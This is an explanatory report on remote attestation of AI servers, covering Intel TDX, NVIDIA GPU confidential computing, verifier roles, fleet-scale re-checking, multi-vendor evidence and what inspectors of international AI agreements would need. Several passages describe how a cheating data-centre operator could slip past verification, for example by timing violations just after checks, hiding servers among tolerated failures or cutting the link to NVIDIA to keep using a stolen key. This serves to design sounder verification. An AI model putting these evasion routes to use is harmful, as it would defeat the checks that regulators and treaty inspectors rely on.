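# Attestation and verification of AI workloads across data centres and cloud providers

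## What is attestation, and how does one AI server prove what it is running?

Attestation is a way for a computer to give someone at a distance signed evidence of which chips it has, which firmware those chips loaded, and which software started on top of them. It exists because an outsider can't easily visit a machine in someone else's building to check what it is doing, and a visit would not help much, since a rack of servers looks the same whatever it runs. The outsider could ask the operator (the company or state that runs the data centre), but the operator may have reasons to lie.

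At least three kinds of outsider need to check what happens inside AI data centres. A hospital that rents a server to run a language model over patient records wants to know that the cloud company's staff can't read the records or secretly replace the software. A regulator wants to know whether the model a company serves to the public is the one it tested for safety. A state that has signed an AI agreement with a rival wants to know that the rival is complying on every machine it owns, including any in buildings it hasn't disclosed. Chip makers built commercial attestation technology for customers like the hospital, and it is harder to determine how far it can meet the needs of the regulator and the state.

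### Hashes, signatures and protected hardware

A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short string of fixed length. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that gives the same string. A 48-byte string, the length Intel uses, can therefore identify a whole operating system. A measurement is the hash of a piece of firmware, software or configuration, which the machine computes and records as it loads that piece.

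A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. The checker also needs to know that the public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA chip and not to a laptop imitating one. This requires a certificate, which is a statement, signed with another key, that the public key belongs to that device. The other key needs a certificate too, and the chain continues until it reaches a key that the checker has already decided to accept, usually the manufacturer's. That last key, together with any component that the checker has to trust without proof, is the root of trust.

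Attestation proves little if the operator can read the private key, or alter the software after the machine has measured it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent both. It is a part of a processor that hardware isolates from the machine's owner and from its other software. Intel's older version, SGX, isolates a single program. Its successor, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), isolates a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares the physical one with others. Normally the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, can read everything inside them. Under TDX, the processor encrypts each protected machine's memory with a separate key. A diagram in Intel's white paper on TDX shows the CPU hardware, two kinds of Intel-supplied code and the component that signs evidence inside the trust boundary. The host operating system, the hypervisor, the BIOS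 and every attached device are outside it, as is the platform's administrator, who has full control of an ordinary server.

A CPU's TEE does not cover attached devices, which is a serious gap for AI because the main computation runs on an attached GPU. NVIDIA closed this gap, starting with the H100, by giving the GPU a TEE too. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) pieces together how this works from patents, talks and the only part of the system whose code is open. The GPU puts most of its memory (90% in the paper's example) behind a firewall. Data passes between the CPU and the GPU only in encrypted form, through a shared buffer that the operator can read but not decrypt. The GPU does not encrypt its own memory, because NVIDIA's threat model excludes an attacker who opens the chip package and probes the wires.

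The GPU cannot do this alone, because its driver runs on the CPU. If the driver sat in ordinary memory, the operator could read the data there before it reached the GPU. In confidential mode, the CPU and its GPUs therefore all run as TEEs and encrypt the traffic between them. Cloud companies already rent out such machines. On the ones that Alibaba Cloud describes, the hypervisor can reset the GPU but can't access the sensitive data on it.

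### Who does what

The standard vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical specifications. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines roles that apply to any make of processor. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The verifier checks the evidence and gives a result. The relying party acts on that result, for instance by granting access. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the device can produce honest evidence. Someone must also supply the reference values, the list of measurements that count as acceptable.

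The verifier is separate from the relying party mostly because evidence is messy and differs from one chip maker to the next. A hospital, for example, doesn't want to keep up with the internals of every GPU driver. If a verifier does that and signs a simple result, the hospital only needs to trust one party and read one format. The attester can fetch the result from the verifier and show it to relying parties, which Birkholz and colleagues compare to showing a passport. Alternatively, the relying party can take the raw evidence and send it to the verifier, which they compare to a background check.

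They also distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of a machine, from trust, which is a choice somebody makes about it. A verifier's result informs that choice but doesn't determine it.

For one server with an Intel CPU and NVIDIA GPUs, the roles fall out like this:

| Role | Who fills it |
|---|---|
| Attester | The TDX virtual machine and the GPUs |
| Endorser | Intel for the CPU, NVIDIA for the GPUs |
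| Source of reference values | NVIDIA for GPU firmware and driver; the customer for its own virtual machine |
| Verifier | Intel's and NVIDIA's online services, or a verifier that the customer runs |
| Relying party | The customer's key server |

Two companies appear in most of the rows, which matters a good deal when the relying party is a government rather than a hospital.

### One server, step by step

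Suppose the hospital has an encrypted model and encrypted records on a rented server, but keeps the decryption key on its own systems. It will send the key only to a machine that passes attestation.

The evidence begins at boot. A loader from Intel measures the TDX module, the layer of Intel software that runs protected virtual machines, into hardware registers. When the hypervisor builds the hospital's virtual machine, the processor measures its initial contents. From there each stage measures the next one before starting it: the firmware measures the operating system's kernel, and so on up. The order is the whole trick. A corrupted kernel can't hide its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before the kernel ran. Nor can later software write a value of its choice into the registers that hold these records. It can only mix a new measurement into what is already there:

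new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

The final value therefore depends on every item added and on their order. TDX has four of these registers, plus separate ones for the TDX module and the machine's initial contents. The IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024) lists the definitions. In Intel's published sample result, three of the four hold values and the fourth is all zeros, which means nothing has added a measurement to it since launch.

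The GPU boots separately and refuses any firmware that NVIDIA has not signed, a check called secure boot. Gu and colleagues explain why attestation is still needed. A signature shows that firmware came from NVIDIA, but NVIDIA also signed older versions that have security flaws. An administrator with access to the host can also change the GPU's security settings without touching the firmware. An outsider therefore needs to learn which version is running and with which settings.

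Software in the virtual machine then executes an instruction that requests a report from the processor. According to Intel's setup guide, hardware instructions carry out every security-critical step of making the report. It holds the measurements and a free field that the virtual machine can fill with its own data. An outsider can't verify the report yet, because its integrity code works only on the same machine. The virtual machine therefore passes it to a quoting enclave, a small SGX program on the same host, which signs it with an attestation key, according to the *Attestation Report* documentation from the cloud-security vendor enclaive. The signed report is called a quote, and a certificate that leads back to Intel covers the key. The service that hosts the quoting enclave runs on the operator's side of the boundary, so the operator can block the quote by switching the service off, but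 any change to the quote breaks the signature.

The software in the virtual machine then sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used only once. This lets the checker confirm that the GPU signed its report after receiving a number nobody could have predicted. Otherwise, the operator could save a good report on Monday, load bad firmware on Tuesday and send Monday's report again. A signed timestamp would also show that the report is recent, but many TEEs have no internal clock, and the operator controls the external one.

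*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a GPU signs the report it returns. NVIDIA gives each GPU a device identity key. At every boot, the GPU derives a new attestation key from measurements of its boot hardware and signs the public half with the identity key. It then uses the attestation key to sign a report containing the nonce, the device's identity, its firmware measurements and its current security settings.

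According to NVIDIA's patents, the factory burns the identity key into fuses in the silicon, and only one engine on the chip can access it. Gu and colleagues could not determine which engine produces the report, because the patents and an NVIDIA presentation name different ones. This makes no difference to the hospital, since both engines are inside the trusted boundary, but it illustrates how much of the root of trust outsiders have to accept without seeing it.

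The verifier then checks the certificate chain and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any certificate in the chain. NVIDIA answers through a live service for device identity certificates, described in its *API Documentation*. The live check is important because the GPU's certificate in Intel's sample result doesn't expire until 31 December 9999. If somebody extracts a key from a GPU, revocation is therefore the only realistic way to retire that key.

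The verifier then compares the report with reference values, which NVIDIA publishes as reference integrity manifests. It reads the driver version and the version of the VBIOS (the GPU's boot firmware) and downloads the manifest for each. Each manifest covers one release of one product, as in the identifier `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05`, which an IETF wiki page shows along with others for network cards and switches. The verifier checks the manifests' signatures, compiles a list of good measurements and compares the report against it item by item. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* page lists the outcomes separately, so a customer can see whether a failure came from the nonce, the measurements or a missing manifest.

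### Joining the CPU's evidence to the GPU's

The verifier now holds two good reports, but they don't yet prove that the virtual machine and the GPU are in the same server. In principle, an operator could pair the quote of an uncompromised virtual machine with the report of a genuine GPU in another rack. Birkholz and colleagues warn more generally that unless something securely ties evidence to the environment it describes, a verifier may accept claims that come from a different, more trustworthy one.

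The available solution is composite attestation, which binds together evidence from several devices and judges it as one. Intel (2026) provides this through its Trust Authority service. Software on the server collects the quote and the GPU report separately and sends both in one request, which can cover up to eight GPUs. Intel checks the quote and forwards the GPU report to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result. Intel then embeds that result in its own signed token. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. Customers can use a local copy of NVIDIA's checker, but it still fetches manifests and revocation status from NVIDIA.

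This procedure combines the CPU and GPU attestation results, but Intel's description does not have either chip sign the other's report, and the documentation allows the GPU to be on a remote server. Software provides the link between the CPU and the GPU. The driver inside the virtual machine opens an encrypted session with the GPU, and a device without the session keys cannot read anything the virtual machine sends. The quote covers the virtual machine's software, so a verifier who knows that software well can reason that it would only have sent data to a GPU it had checked. This is a decent argument, but it depends entirely on the guest software. A verifier who accepts the two reports without having examined that software has not shown that they belong together.

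A token can report mixed results, and the relying party applies its own policy to decide whether they are good enough. Intel's sample token, which is valid for five minutes, reports that the GPUs passed but marks the CPU platform as out of date and lists six security advisories against it. In another sample, which covers two GPUs in one server, the first passes and the second fails because its driver and VBIOS versions don't match the manifests. The hospital could refuse the whole server or take only the second GPU out of use.

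If the policy accepts the result, the hospital's key server releases the key. Until then, the data on the operator's server stays encrypted. The virtual machine can put the hash of a fresh public key in the free field of its quote, and the key server can then encrypt the hospital's key so that only this virtual machine can decrypt it. Birkholz and colleagues include this among their reference uses, with the example of a company that has shipped an encrypted machine-learning model to other people's devices and gives the key only to devices that pass attestation.

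Cloud customers usually start their programs through Kubernetes, software that manages applications across many machines. Schambach and colleagues found that a Kubernetes administrator can still open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine, where the data is unencrypted. Their system therefore uses a module in the virtual machine's kernel, which the boot process has already measured, to hash the application and sign the hash. A separate service releases secrets only to that application. The system also disables the functions that would let an administrator dump the application's memory.

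In their tests, the ordinary CPU and GPU attestation took 1.16 seconds on average, and the extra layer took about 0.015 seconds. But they used a pre-production system whose signatures led to a different Intel root key, so they skipped the function that verifies the quote. They also skipped some of the H200's measurements because their verifier lacked reference values for them. These omissions are harmless in a speed test, but they show how an attestation can run from end to end and return a pass with some of the checks left out.

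### What the evidence covers

If every check ran and nobody has broken the hardware, the hospital has good grounds to believe that it is dealing with a genuine Intel CPU and genuine NVIDIA GPUs, that they run known firmware in confidential mode, and that the virtual machine started from a known image. People have broken such hardware, though, and an operator with physical access to the machine is well placed to try. Intel itself says only that software uses attestation to demonstrate that it "has been properly instantiated on a platform".

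The word "instantiated" matters because measurements describe the machine at launch. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine's state may change immediately after it produces evidence, and that a nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The signed values may be much older. For example, a server that booted in March can sign its March measurements in October with a fresh nonce.

Launch measurements leave out most of what a regulator would ask about an AI workload. A virtual machine that starts with a standard operating system, a GPU driver and a general machine-learning library has the same measurements whether it then loads a small translation model or a stolen frontier model, because the weights are a file that the library reads later. The same image can also be used both to answer customers' questions and to train a new model on forbidden data. The user's purpose is even harder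 to verify, because there is nothing to hash. A program that predicts protein structures has the same measurement whatever the user intends to do with the protein.

Measuring more components helps somewhat. A virtual machine can hash the weights as it loads them, and Schambach and colleagues' module hashes the application. But a program's hash doesn't show which files the program reads afterwards, unless the program itself restricts them.

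That last condition explains why launch evidence is useful to the hospital, which suspects the operator but trusts its own software. If the hospital builds an image that loads one particular model, accepts requests only from its own staff and does nothing else, evidence of what started is also fairly good evidence of what happens later.

An inspecting party, meaning a state or regulator that checks evidence under a rule or treaty, is in nearly the opposite position from the hospital, because it suspects the people who wrote the software. It receives the hash of a program it may never have seen, and the encryption that shuts out the hospital's cloud company also shuts out the inspector. Confidential mode is a setting, so an operator with something to hide can leave it off. The operator can also run the suspicious job on another server and send evidence only from the one that isn't running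 it.

### What an inspecting party has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, work out what such a party would need. Theirs is a RAND working paper, not yet peer reviewed, which draws on the literature and 18 interviews with experts, and its framework started from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material. They assume that operators first make confidential declarations of which large computing clusters they own and what they use them for, down to the model weights, the code and the data. The inspecting party then has to establish four things:

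1. The operator has described its declared work truthfully. It really did the training, the answering of requests or the non-AI computing that it declared.
2. The declared work obeys the rules. An operator might honestly declare a model that lacks a required approval, or training data that contains prohibited biological sequences, and hope that nobody notices.
3. Nothing at the known sites is missing from the declarations.
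4. No site is hidden, and no large collection of chips either, even one that the operator has scattered over many places.

The four points cover every case. Any large use of AI chips is either declared or undeclared. If it is declared, the description is false, or it is true and the use either breaks a rule or complies. An undeclared use ran either on chips that the inspecting party knows about or on chips that it doesn't. So if all four points hold, there is no violation, at least at the scale the paper covers, which means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Smaller jobs can go undetected. Baker and colleagues accept this partly because detecting them would mean intruding on small clusters and even consumer hardware.

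A cheating operator needs only one opening and will choose the best. Write p₁ to p₄ for the chance of catching a violation under each of the four headings, and the chance of catching a rational cheat is roughly

P ≈ min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄)

If the inspecting party has a 95% chance of catching a false declaration, a rule-breaking job or undeclared work at a known site, but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, its real chance of catching a violation is about 20%. Perfecting the other three checks won't raise it. Baker and colleagues admit that this estimate is flawed, because an operator could split one violation between a bit of unreported time at a known site and a modest hidden cluster, each too small to count. They suggest setting the threshold for each check below the overall rule's threshold, for example at half.

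Evidence from a single server mainly helps check whether declarations are true, and it can do so only in part, by confirming that a declared machine is genuine and started with the declared software. Baker and colleagues think the same hardware could do more. If no operator could switch off secure boot, chips might sign a certificate for every job they ran. The certificates would help check whether declarations were true, whether jobs followed the rules, and whether known sites were running undeclared work. Baker and colleagues offer this as an outline, and they doubt that the security features of current chips are robust enough for it. It also wouldn't reveal a hidden data centre, because nobody can request evidence from a machine they don't know exists.

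How much of this an outsider needs depends on the claim. The hospital wants to know that its own job ran as described, and doesn't need to know what else runs in the building. A regulator checking that a company tested the model it now serves needs only the first two points, and only for that model. But if a rule forbids something, such as training any model above a certain size, the inspector needs all four points, because an operator who breaks the rule is unlikely to do so on the machines it has declared.

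## What changes when thousands of servers at many sites must be attested?

Attesting one server takes about a second. An AI company may have more than ten thousand servers at several sites, which makes attestation harder in four ways. The verifier has to keep up with the requests. Evidence goes stale, so someone has to decide how often to request it again. Reference values change whenever the operator installs a patch or replaces a broken part. A large training run needs hundreds or thousands of servers at the same time, so one server's failed check can delay all the others.

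### The verifier's load

Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 attestations of one virtual machine with one H200 GPU, with a standard deviation of 0.03 seconds. They timed each attestation from when the virtual machine started the process until it received the verifier's answer. A real deployment would probably be slower. Besides the checks they skipped, their verifier ran on the same physical server as the virtual machine, which removed any network delay, and a local cache already held Intel's certificates. AI servers also commonly have eight GPUs.

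Still, the figure is good enough for some rough arithmetic. Suppose an operator has 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 eight-GPU servers, and every server goes through attestation once a minute:

requests per second = 12,500 / 60 ≈ 208

attestations in progress = 208 × 1.16 ≈ 240

Ordinary web services handle much more than this. The second figure also overstates the verifier's share of the work, since the 1.16 seconds include the time the server spends collecting its own evidence. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that a GPU's report holds 64 measurement records. The verifier would therefore compare about 6.4 million hashes a minute, which one computer can do easily. Checking signatures takes longer, but the verifier can check each server separately, so the operator can add more verifiers.

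The vendors' online services are a tighter limit. Intel's sample result shows live revocation checks on three certificate chains for each GPU, one for the GPU itself and one for each of the two manifests that hold its reference values. A verifier that ran these checks and downloaded both manifests every time would send at least five queries per GPU, or more than 8,000 a second for the whole fleet.

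Caching removes many of these requests. If all the GPUs run the same driver and VBIOS, one copy of each manifest serves the whole fleet. According to an IETF wiki page, NVIDIA's manifest service doesn't specify how long to keep a copy, so each client sets its own limit. But every GPU has its own certificate, so the verifier still needs 100,000 separate revocation responses. In Intel's sample, the revocation queries also carry a nonce, so a cached response would fail the check.

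Intel warns that NVIDIA may throttle requests that come without an API key, which is a customer's access code. The nonce can also expire before a slow response arrives, and Intel recommends that the customer's software try again when that happens. Retrying is fine for one server, but after a power cut 12,500 servers may restart and send requests at once, and a verifier built for 208 requests a second needs a minute to clear the queue. Servers whose nonces have expired by then will send new requests, making the queue longer. The operator can spread the requests over several minutes, but this leaves GPUs idle for longer.

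### How often to ask again

If something changes after a check, the verifier can't find out until the next one. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, measured this delay with a system designed for supercomputers. It records what AI agents do, such as which files they open, and sends signed evidence to a verifier at a fixed interval. The verifier detected a violation after about 0.05 seconds with checks every 0.1 seconds, 0.5 seconds with checks every second, and 5 seconds with checks every 10 seconds. Over the same three intervals, the verifier's CPU use fell from 0.44% to 0.039% and then to 0.0039%.

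The detection delay was half the interval because Li and colleagues placed each violation midway between two checks. Violations at random moments would give the same average, but an operator who knows the schedule could act just after a check and go undetected for nearly the whole interval. The researchers ran these tests on a single server, with three repetitions for each type of violation, and their evidence concerned the behaviour of software, not the state of the hardware. The study supports calculating the delay from the interval, but it didn't measure a GPU fleet.

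For the 12,500 servers above, that arithmetic looks like this, with 1.16 seconds for each attestation and changes at random moments:

| Interval | Requests per second | In progress at once | Average wait before a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 12,500 | 14,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| 1 minute | 208 | 240 | 30 seconds |
| 72 minutes | 2.9 | 3 | 36 minutes |
| 1 day | 0.14 | fewer than 1 | 12 hours |

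The top row is impossible for the setup that Schambach and colleagues timed, because each server would have to start its next attestation before it had finished the last. The 72-minute interval comes from *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), which describes a network that uses GPUs in strangers' machines and repeats attestation about that often. The network also puts the GPU report into the free field of the CPU's quote, so that one signature covers both. Intel's own composite procedure doesn't do this.

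Attesting a server more often helps only if the evidence can change between checks. According to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), the attestation that clouds deploy for confidential virtual machines mostly covers the launch. Repeating it can still reveal that someone has restarted the server with different software or taken a GPU out of confidential mode, but not that an intruder has broken into a running program without loading anything the machine measures.

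Some systems measure software after launch. Keylime, an open-source project, uses a Linux feature that hashes files as programs open them, and a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that signs the record of these hashes. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reports a test in which someone ran an unapproved script on a server. Keylime could detect such a violation in under a second, and it took about three seconds to cut the server off from the others by revoking its network key. This is much closer to what people expect from "continuous attestation", but the verifier needs a reference value for every file a healthy server might run.

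Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes attestation at certain events, including just before the scheduler gives a machine work. A machine that passes gets short-lived credentials, which its jobs need to use other services. The attestation load then depends mostly on how many jobs start. A check at the start gives little assurance over a three-month training run, so long jobs also need repeated checks.

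How often servers must be attested depends on who is verifying them. The hospital gets most of its protection from withholding the decryption key until the server passes, because a compromised server that already has the key could leak many records within a minute. For an inspecting party looking for the kind of violation Baker and colleagues had in mind, involving thousands of chips over several months, checking each server once a day could be enough. That amounts to one request every seven seconds across the fleet. The checks would have to come at unpredictable times, and the operator must not be able to restart a server with the approved software before the nonce expires. Under those conditions, a server that runs forbidden software half the time has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten daily checks in a row.

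### Keeping the reference values current

Suppose a server's measurements depend on five components, say the TDX module, the virtual machine's firmware, its kernel, the GPU driver and the VBIOS. While the operator is rolling out updates, the verifier accepts three versions of each. The number of valid states is

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

A sixth component would make it 729. Jing, Steiner and colleagues call this a "combinatorial explosion" in *Using Recursive Attestation to Scale Trust in Modern Heterogeneous Cloud Architectures* (2025). They add that harmless settings can change measurements too. For example, some clouds pass a virtual machine its memory configuration through the BIOS, so two machines running the same software with different amounts of memory can produce different hashes.

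The verifier needs 243 reference values if it receives only a single hash from a register that combines all five components. If the server also sends the list of individual measurements, as Keylime does, the verifier needs only 15. It recomputes the final hash from the list, compares it with the signed one, and then looks up each measurement separately. But this means the verifier accepts all 243 combinations, including some that nobody has tested together, such as the newest driver on the oldest VBIOS.

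Google avoids the list of combinations by writing a separate policy for each machine. Its management software has a record of which parts the machine should contain and which software it should run, and it produces a signed document with the expected measurements for each boot stage. Many of Google's machines have several roots of trust, such as one for the main CPU and another for a network card, and the policy gives the unique identity and expected firmware of each. Each machine therefore has only one acceptable state. This works because Google knows its own inventory. An outside verifier that used these policies would be accepting the operator's account of what should be in the machine.

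Every patch changes the list of expected values. The verifier needs the new values before the first server restarts, or healthy servers will fail attestation. In experiments that *PRA-TLS* (2026) summarises, Ruffin and colleagues found that unexpected operating system updates caused false alarms in Keylime. They also found five ways for an attacker to evade the check. At Google, most attestation failures come from bugs in software rollouts, not from attacks. When failures rise during a rollout, Google's systems stop it automatically so that a bad update doesn't take down the rest of the fleet.

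Withdrawing old values is harder, because the old version is often the one with a security flaw. If an operator can restart 500 servers a day, patching 12,500 takes 25 days. Rejecting the old version on the first day shuts down nearly the whole fleet, while accepting it until the last day lets thousands of servers with a known flaw pass verification. A deadline is the obvious compromise, but it gives an operator who wants to exploit the flaw a good excuse to patch slowly.

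AMD processors also need new certificates after a firmware update. According to the IETF's *amd key distribution service* page, each certificate covers one physical CPU combined with one set of firmware, so a verifier can see which firmware a signature is tied to. For sites without internet access, Anjuna's *Provisioning attestation certificates for offline verification* tells administrators to repeat the certificate installation after each update. With two AMD CPUs in each of the 12,500 servers, every update requires 25,000 new certificates.

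Parts also break and have to be replaced. If an operator replaces 5% of its 100,000 GPUs in a year, about 14 new ones arrive every day, each with its own identity key. After a repair, Google updates its record of the machine's hardware and generates a new policy from it. Without that step, a legitimate replacement would look like unauthorised hardware. An inspecting party would also want to know where the old GPUs went, since a chip reported as broken could still be in use elsewhere.

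### When a job needs every server

Suppose a training run uses 1,000 servers, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing its check for some innocent reason. If the failures are independent, the chance that all of them pass is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Even if every server is 99.9% reliable, nearly two runs in three would not start on time. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) gives an industry view of the same problem. It describes AI supercomputers as having "almost no slack", and warns that one bad signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected.

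If the failures are temporary, such as a lost network packet, a second try raises the chance that all 1,000 servers pass to about 99.9%. If the failures last, having three spare servers gives about a 98% chance of finding 1,000 that pass.

Repeated checks during the run bring the problem back. Checking a thousand servers once a minute means 1.44 million checks a day. Even if only one check in a million raises a false alarm, that is one or two a day, and a three-month run that stopped for each would stop about 130 times.

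Failures are not really independent, because a bad update or the loss of a shared service affects many servers at once. Phala (2025), which runs confidential virtual machines for customers, described an outage in August 2025 after the Intel service that hosts the quoting enclave stopped on one of its servers. No virtual machine on that server could then produce a quote, and Phala's monitoring did not detect the failure. Retrying would not have helped, because the fault was in the service that produces the evidence, not in the software being attested.

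An operator therefore needs to decide before the job starts what to do if some servers fail attestation. A server that doesn't respond is probably broken, while one that returns the wrong measurements may be compromised, so the operator should treat them differently. It should revoke the keys of a server with wrong measurements at once, because in a large training run that server may hold part of the model and can corrupt the result for everyone. It seems reasonable to give a server that doesn't respond a few minutes before a spare takes over from the last saved copy of the model.

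An inspecting party must also consider that a cheating operator could hide servers among the failures the party tolerates. If the party accepts that 0.1% of servers are failing at any time, the operator can use about 12 servers, or 100 GPUs, as it likes. This is far below the scale that Baker and colleagues set out to detect. If unreliable attestation forces the party to tolerate 10%, the operator can use 10,000 GPUs.

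### Services on other people's machines

So far, one verifier has checked every server. But applications often depend on services that run elsewhere and belong to someone else. Jing and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for cancer in medical scans. Its front end runs on an ordinary CPU, sends the scans to another company's GPU inference service, and stores files with a cloud storage service. The storage service may itself use another storage company that is hidden from the program. A hospital using the program would need reference values for all of these services, on every machine where they might run, and cloud schedulers start and stop copies of a service all day.

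Recursive attestation splits this task. Each service checks only the services it uses directly, and each of those checks the next. In the design by Jing and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. An infrastructure agent, itself inside a TEE, checks the hardware and basic software of every machine. It contains the code for each chip maker's evidence, so customers don't need it.
2. If a machine passes, a deployment agent on that machine receives a secret key that the whole cluster shares.
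3. The customer attests the infrastructure agent once, including its policy, and encrypts its instructions to the cluster. The cloud's scheduler can choose a machine for the job, but only a machine that has passed can decrypt the instructions.
4. The deployment agent starts the program and hashes the parts of the instructions that affect its behaviour. It leaves out details such as memory size. All equivalent copies of a service therefore have the same hash, which Jing and colleagues call an abstract service identity.
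5. When one service connects to another, it compares that identity with the one it expects. The identity also covers the rules by which the other service checks its own suppliers.

A central agent greatly reduces the number of attestations needed when many machines talk to each other. If 1,000 servers attested one another in pairs, they would need 499,500 attestations, compared with 1,000 with a central agent.

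Jing and colleagues tested a prototype on two servers. Starting a program took a median of 17,988 microseconds with the identity checks and 17,731 without, and the increase stayed below 3% throughout. Connecting to a service took 63 to 141 microseconds with the checks and 45 to 55 without. These delays are small, but the team had not yet built the infrastructure agent, so the timings leave out hardware attestation, which is the slow part. A test on two servers also can't show how the agent would perform with thousands.

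The shared key is also a weakness in the design. Machines that hold it trust one another without further checks, so anyone who extracts it from one machine could read other customers' instructions and pose as a legitimate part of the cluster. Jing and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels (such as leaks through timing) from their threat model. This may be acceptable for an operator's own cluster, but an inspecting party would worry about it more because the operator has all the machines in its own building.

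### From servers to racks

New hardware makes the rack, rather than the server, the unit that a verifier checks. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, and NVIDIA has extended confidential computing across all of it. An operator with 100,000 GPUs would have about 1,400 racks to verify instead of 12,500 eight-GPU servers, but each check would cover more components. If every CPU and GPU has a 99.9% chance of passing, a whole rack passes only about 90% of the time, even before counting its switches and network cards. Each failure also idles 72 GPUs instead of eight.

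The rack also makes it more urgent to prove that the parts belong together. With Intel's limit of eight GPUs per request, 72 GPUs would take nine requests, plus proof that all nine cover the same rack. In a conference abstract, Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, describe a multi-node solution for confidential computing on Vera Rubin and mention extending attestation to fleet monitoring. Yet the challenges they have encountered include binding separate components to prevent relayed or substituted evidence. The companies that sell and run such racks evidently don't have a common solution yet.

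### When a vendor's service is out of reach

An operator with many sites will probably want a verifier at each, because a local one avoids long network delays and keeps working when another site goes down. But a local copy of NVIDIA's verifier still depends on NVIDIA's online services. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a fuller version, Trust Outpost, which stores reference values and revocation data on the customer's premises and is meant for very large or disconnected sites. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it.

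Google's internal system goes further. It stores each machine's signed policy on the machine itself and sends revocation lists to the verifiers in advance, so no outside service has to respond during a check. Google can still push urgent revocations quickly. It built the system this way because its job schedulers must stay available, and every extra service they depend on could bring them down.

If the verifier has no usable copy and can't reach the vendor, it has to either refuse the server or accept it based on old information. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* specifies that attestation should fail before anyone releases a key if certificates or reference data are missing or out of date. Other products leave the choice to the customer. Secret Network, which rents out confidential virtual machines, has a tool that by default uses stored certificates if AMD's service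 is unreachable or limits requests. The tool also has a strict mode that fails instead. Anjuna's software stops when its revocation list is too old, and the company's documentation suggests either supplying a new list or relaxing the age limit.

A disconnected site eventually has to replace its stored copies, if necessary with new ones brought in on a disk. In Intel's sample result, the certificates for the two manifests expire in October and December 2027, and NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists expired certificates among the causes of failed checks.

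Stored revocation data also limits what frequent checks can achieve. Suppose somebody extracts the key from a GPU, and NVIDIA revokes its certificate. The longest time for which customers may go on accepting that GPU is roughly

age limit of the stored data + attestation interval + lifetime of the verifier's result

With a one-day limit, a check every minute and a result that is valid for five minutes, the total is 24 hours and 6 minutes. Checking every second would shorten this by less than a minute.

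The operator also controls the network at its own site, so an outage may be deliberate. If the verifier accepts old data, an operator with a stolen key can block the connection to NVIDIA and keep using the key. If the verifier refuses old data, the operator can cut the connection to avoid a check and report a fault. The age limit on the data determines how long the operator can keep using a stolen key, so an inspecting party would want to set that limit itself rather than leave it in the operator's configuration file.

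## Can one verifier read evidence from different chip makers and clouds?

A company that rents AI servers from several clouds ends up with a mix of Intel, AMD and perhaps Arm CPUs, and sometimes accelerators from more than one maker. Each maker has its own evidence format, certificates and names for much the same things. One verifier can read all of it if it has code for each kind of evidence, as the infrastructure agent in Jing and colleagues' design does. Shared formats reduce the amount of code, but they don't solve the harder problem, which is that a pass from one vendor can mean less than a pass from another.

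### What each platform attests

*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) lists four technologies whose hardware signs attestation reports: Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP, Arm's CCA and NVIDIA's confidential computing. The draft comes from two security companies and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. SEV-SNP and CCA do roughly the same job as TDX, isolating a whole virtual machine from the cloud that hosts it. Amazon's cloud, AWS, has its own system, Nitro, which can isolate a program in an enclave, a sealed part of a rented server.

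| Platform | What the evidence covers | Whose key the signature leads back to |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | The TDX module, the virtual machine's initial contents and later boot stages | Intel's |
| AMD SEV-SNP | The virtual machine's initial contents and the processor's firmware version | AMD's |
| Arm CCA | The platform's firmware and the protected virtual machine | The Arm platform's root key |
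| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The enclave's image, including its kernel and application | AWS's |
| NVIDIA data-centre GPUs from the H100 on | GPU firmware, driver version and security settings | NVIDIA's |
| NVIDIA V100, and consumer cards such as the RTX 5090 | Nothing signed | Nobody's |
| Google TPU, AWS Trainium, AMD Instinct, Huawei Ascend | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

NVIDIA is the only accelerator maker on Spina and colleagues' list, which omits Google's TPUs, AWS's Trainium, AMD's Instinct and Huawei's Ascend. Those chips may still be able to produce evidence, but a verifier can't assume that they do. This is a large gap for a state checking a rival's data centres, since the rival may well be using Ascend chips.

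Even the CPUs differ in what they record. Intel TDX has four registers for recording what the virtual machine loads after launch. An AMD report has no equivalent, so evidence about later boot stages has to come from elsewhere, such as a software TPM running inside the protected machine. With Nitro, AWS designs the hardware, runs the cloud and signs the evidence, so a customer who is worried about AWS still has to trust it.

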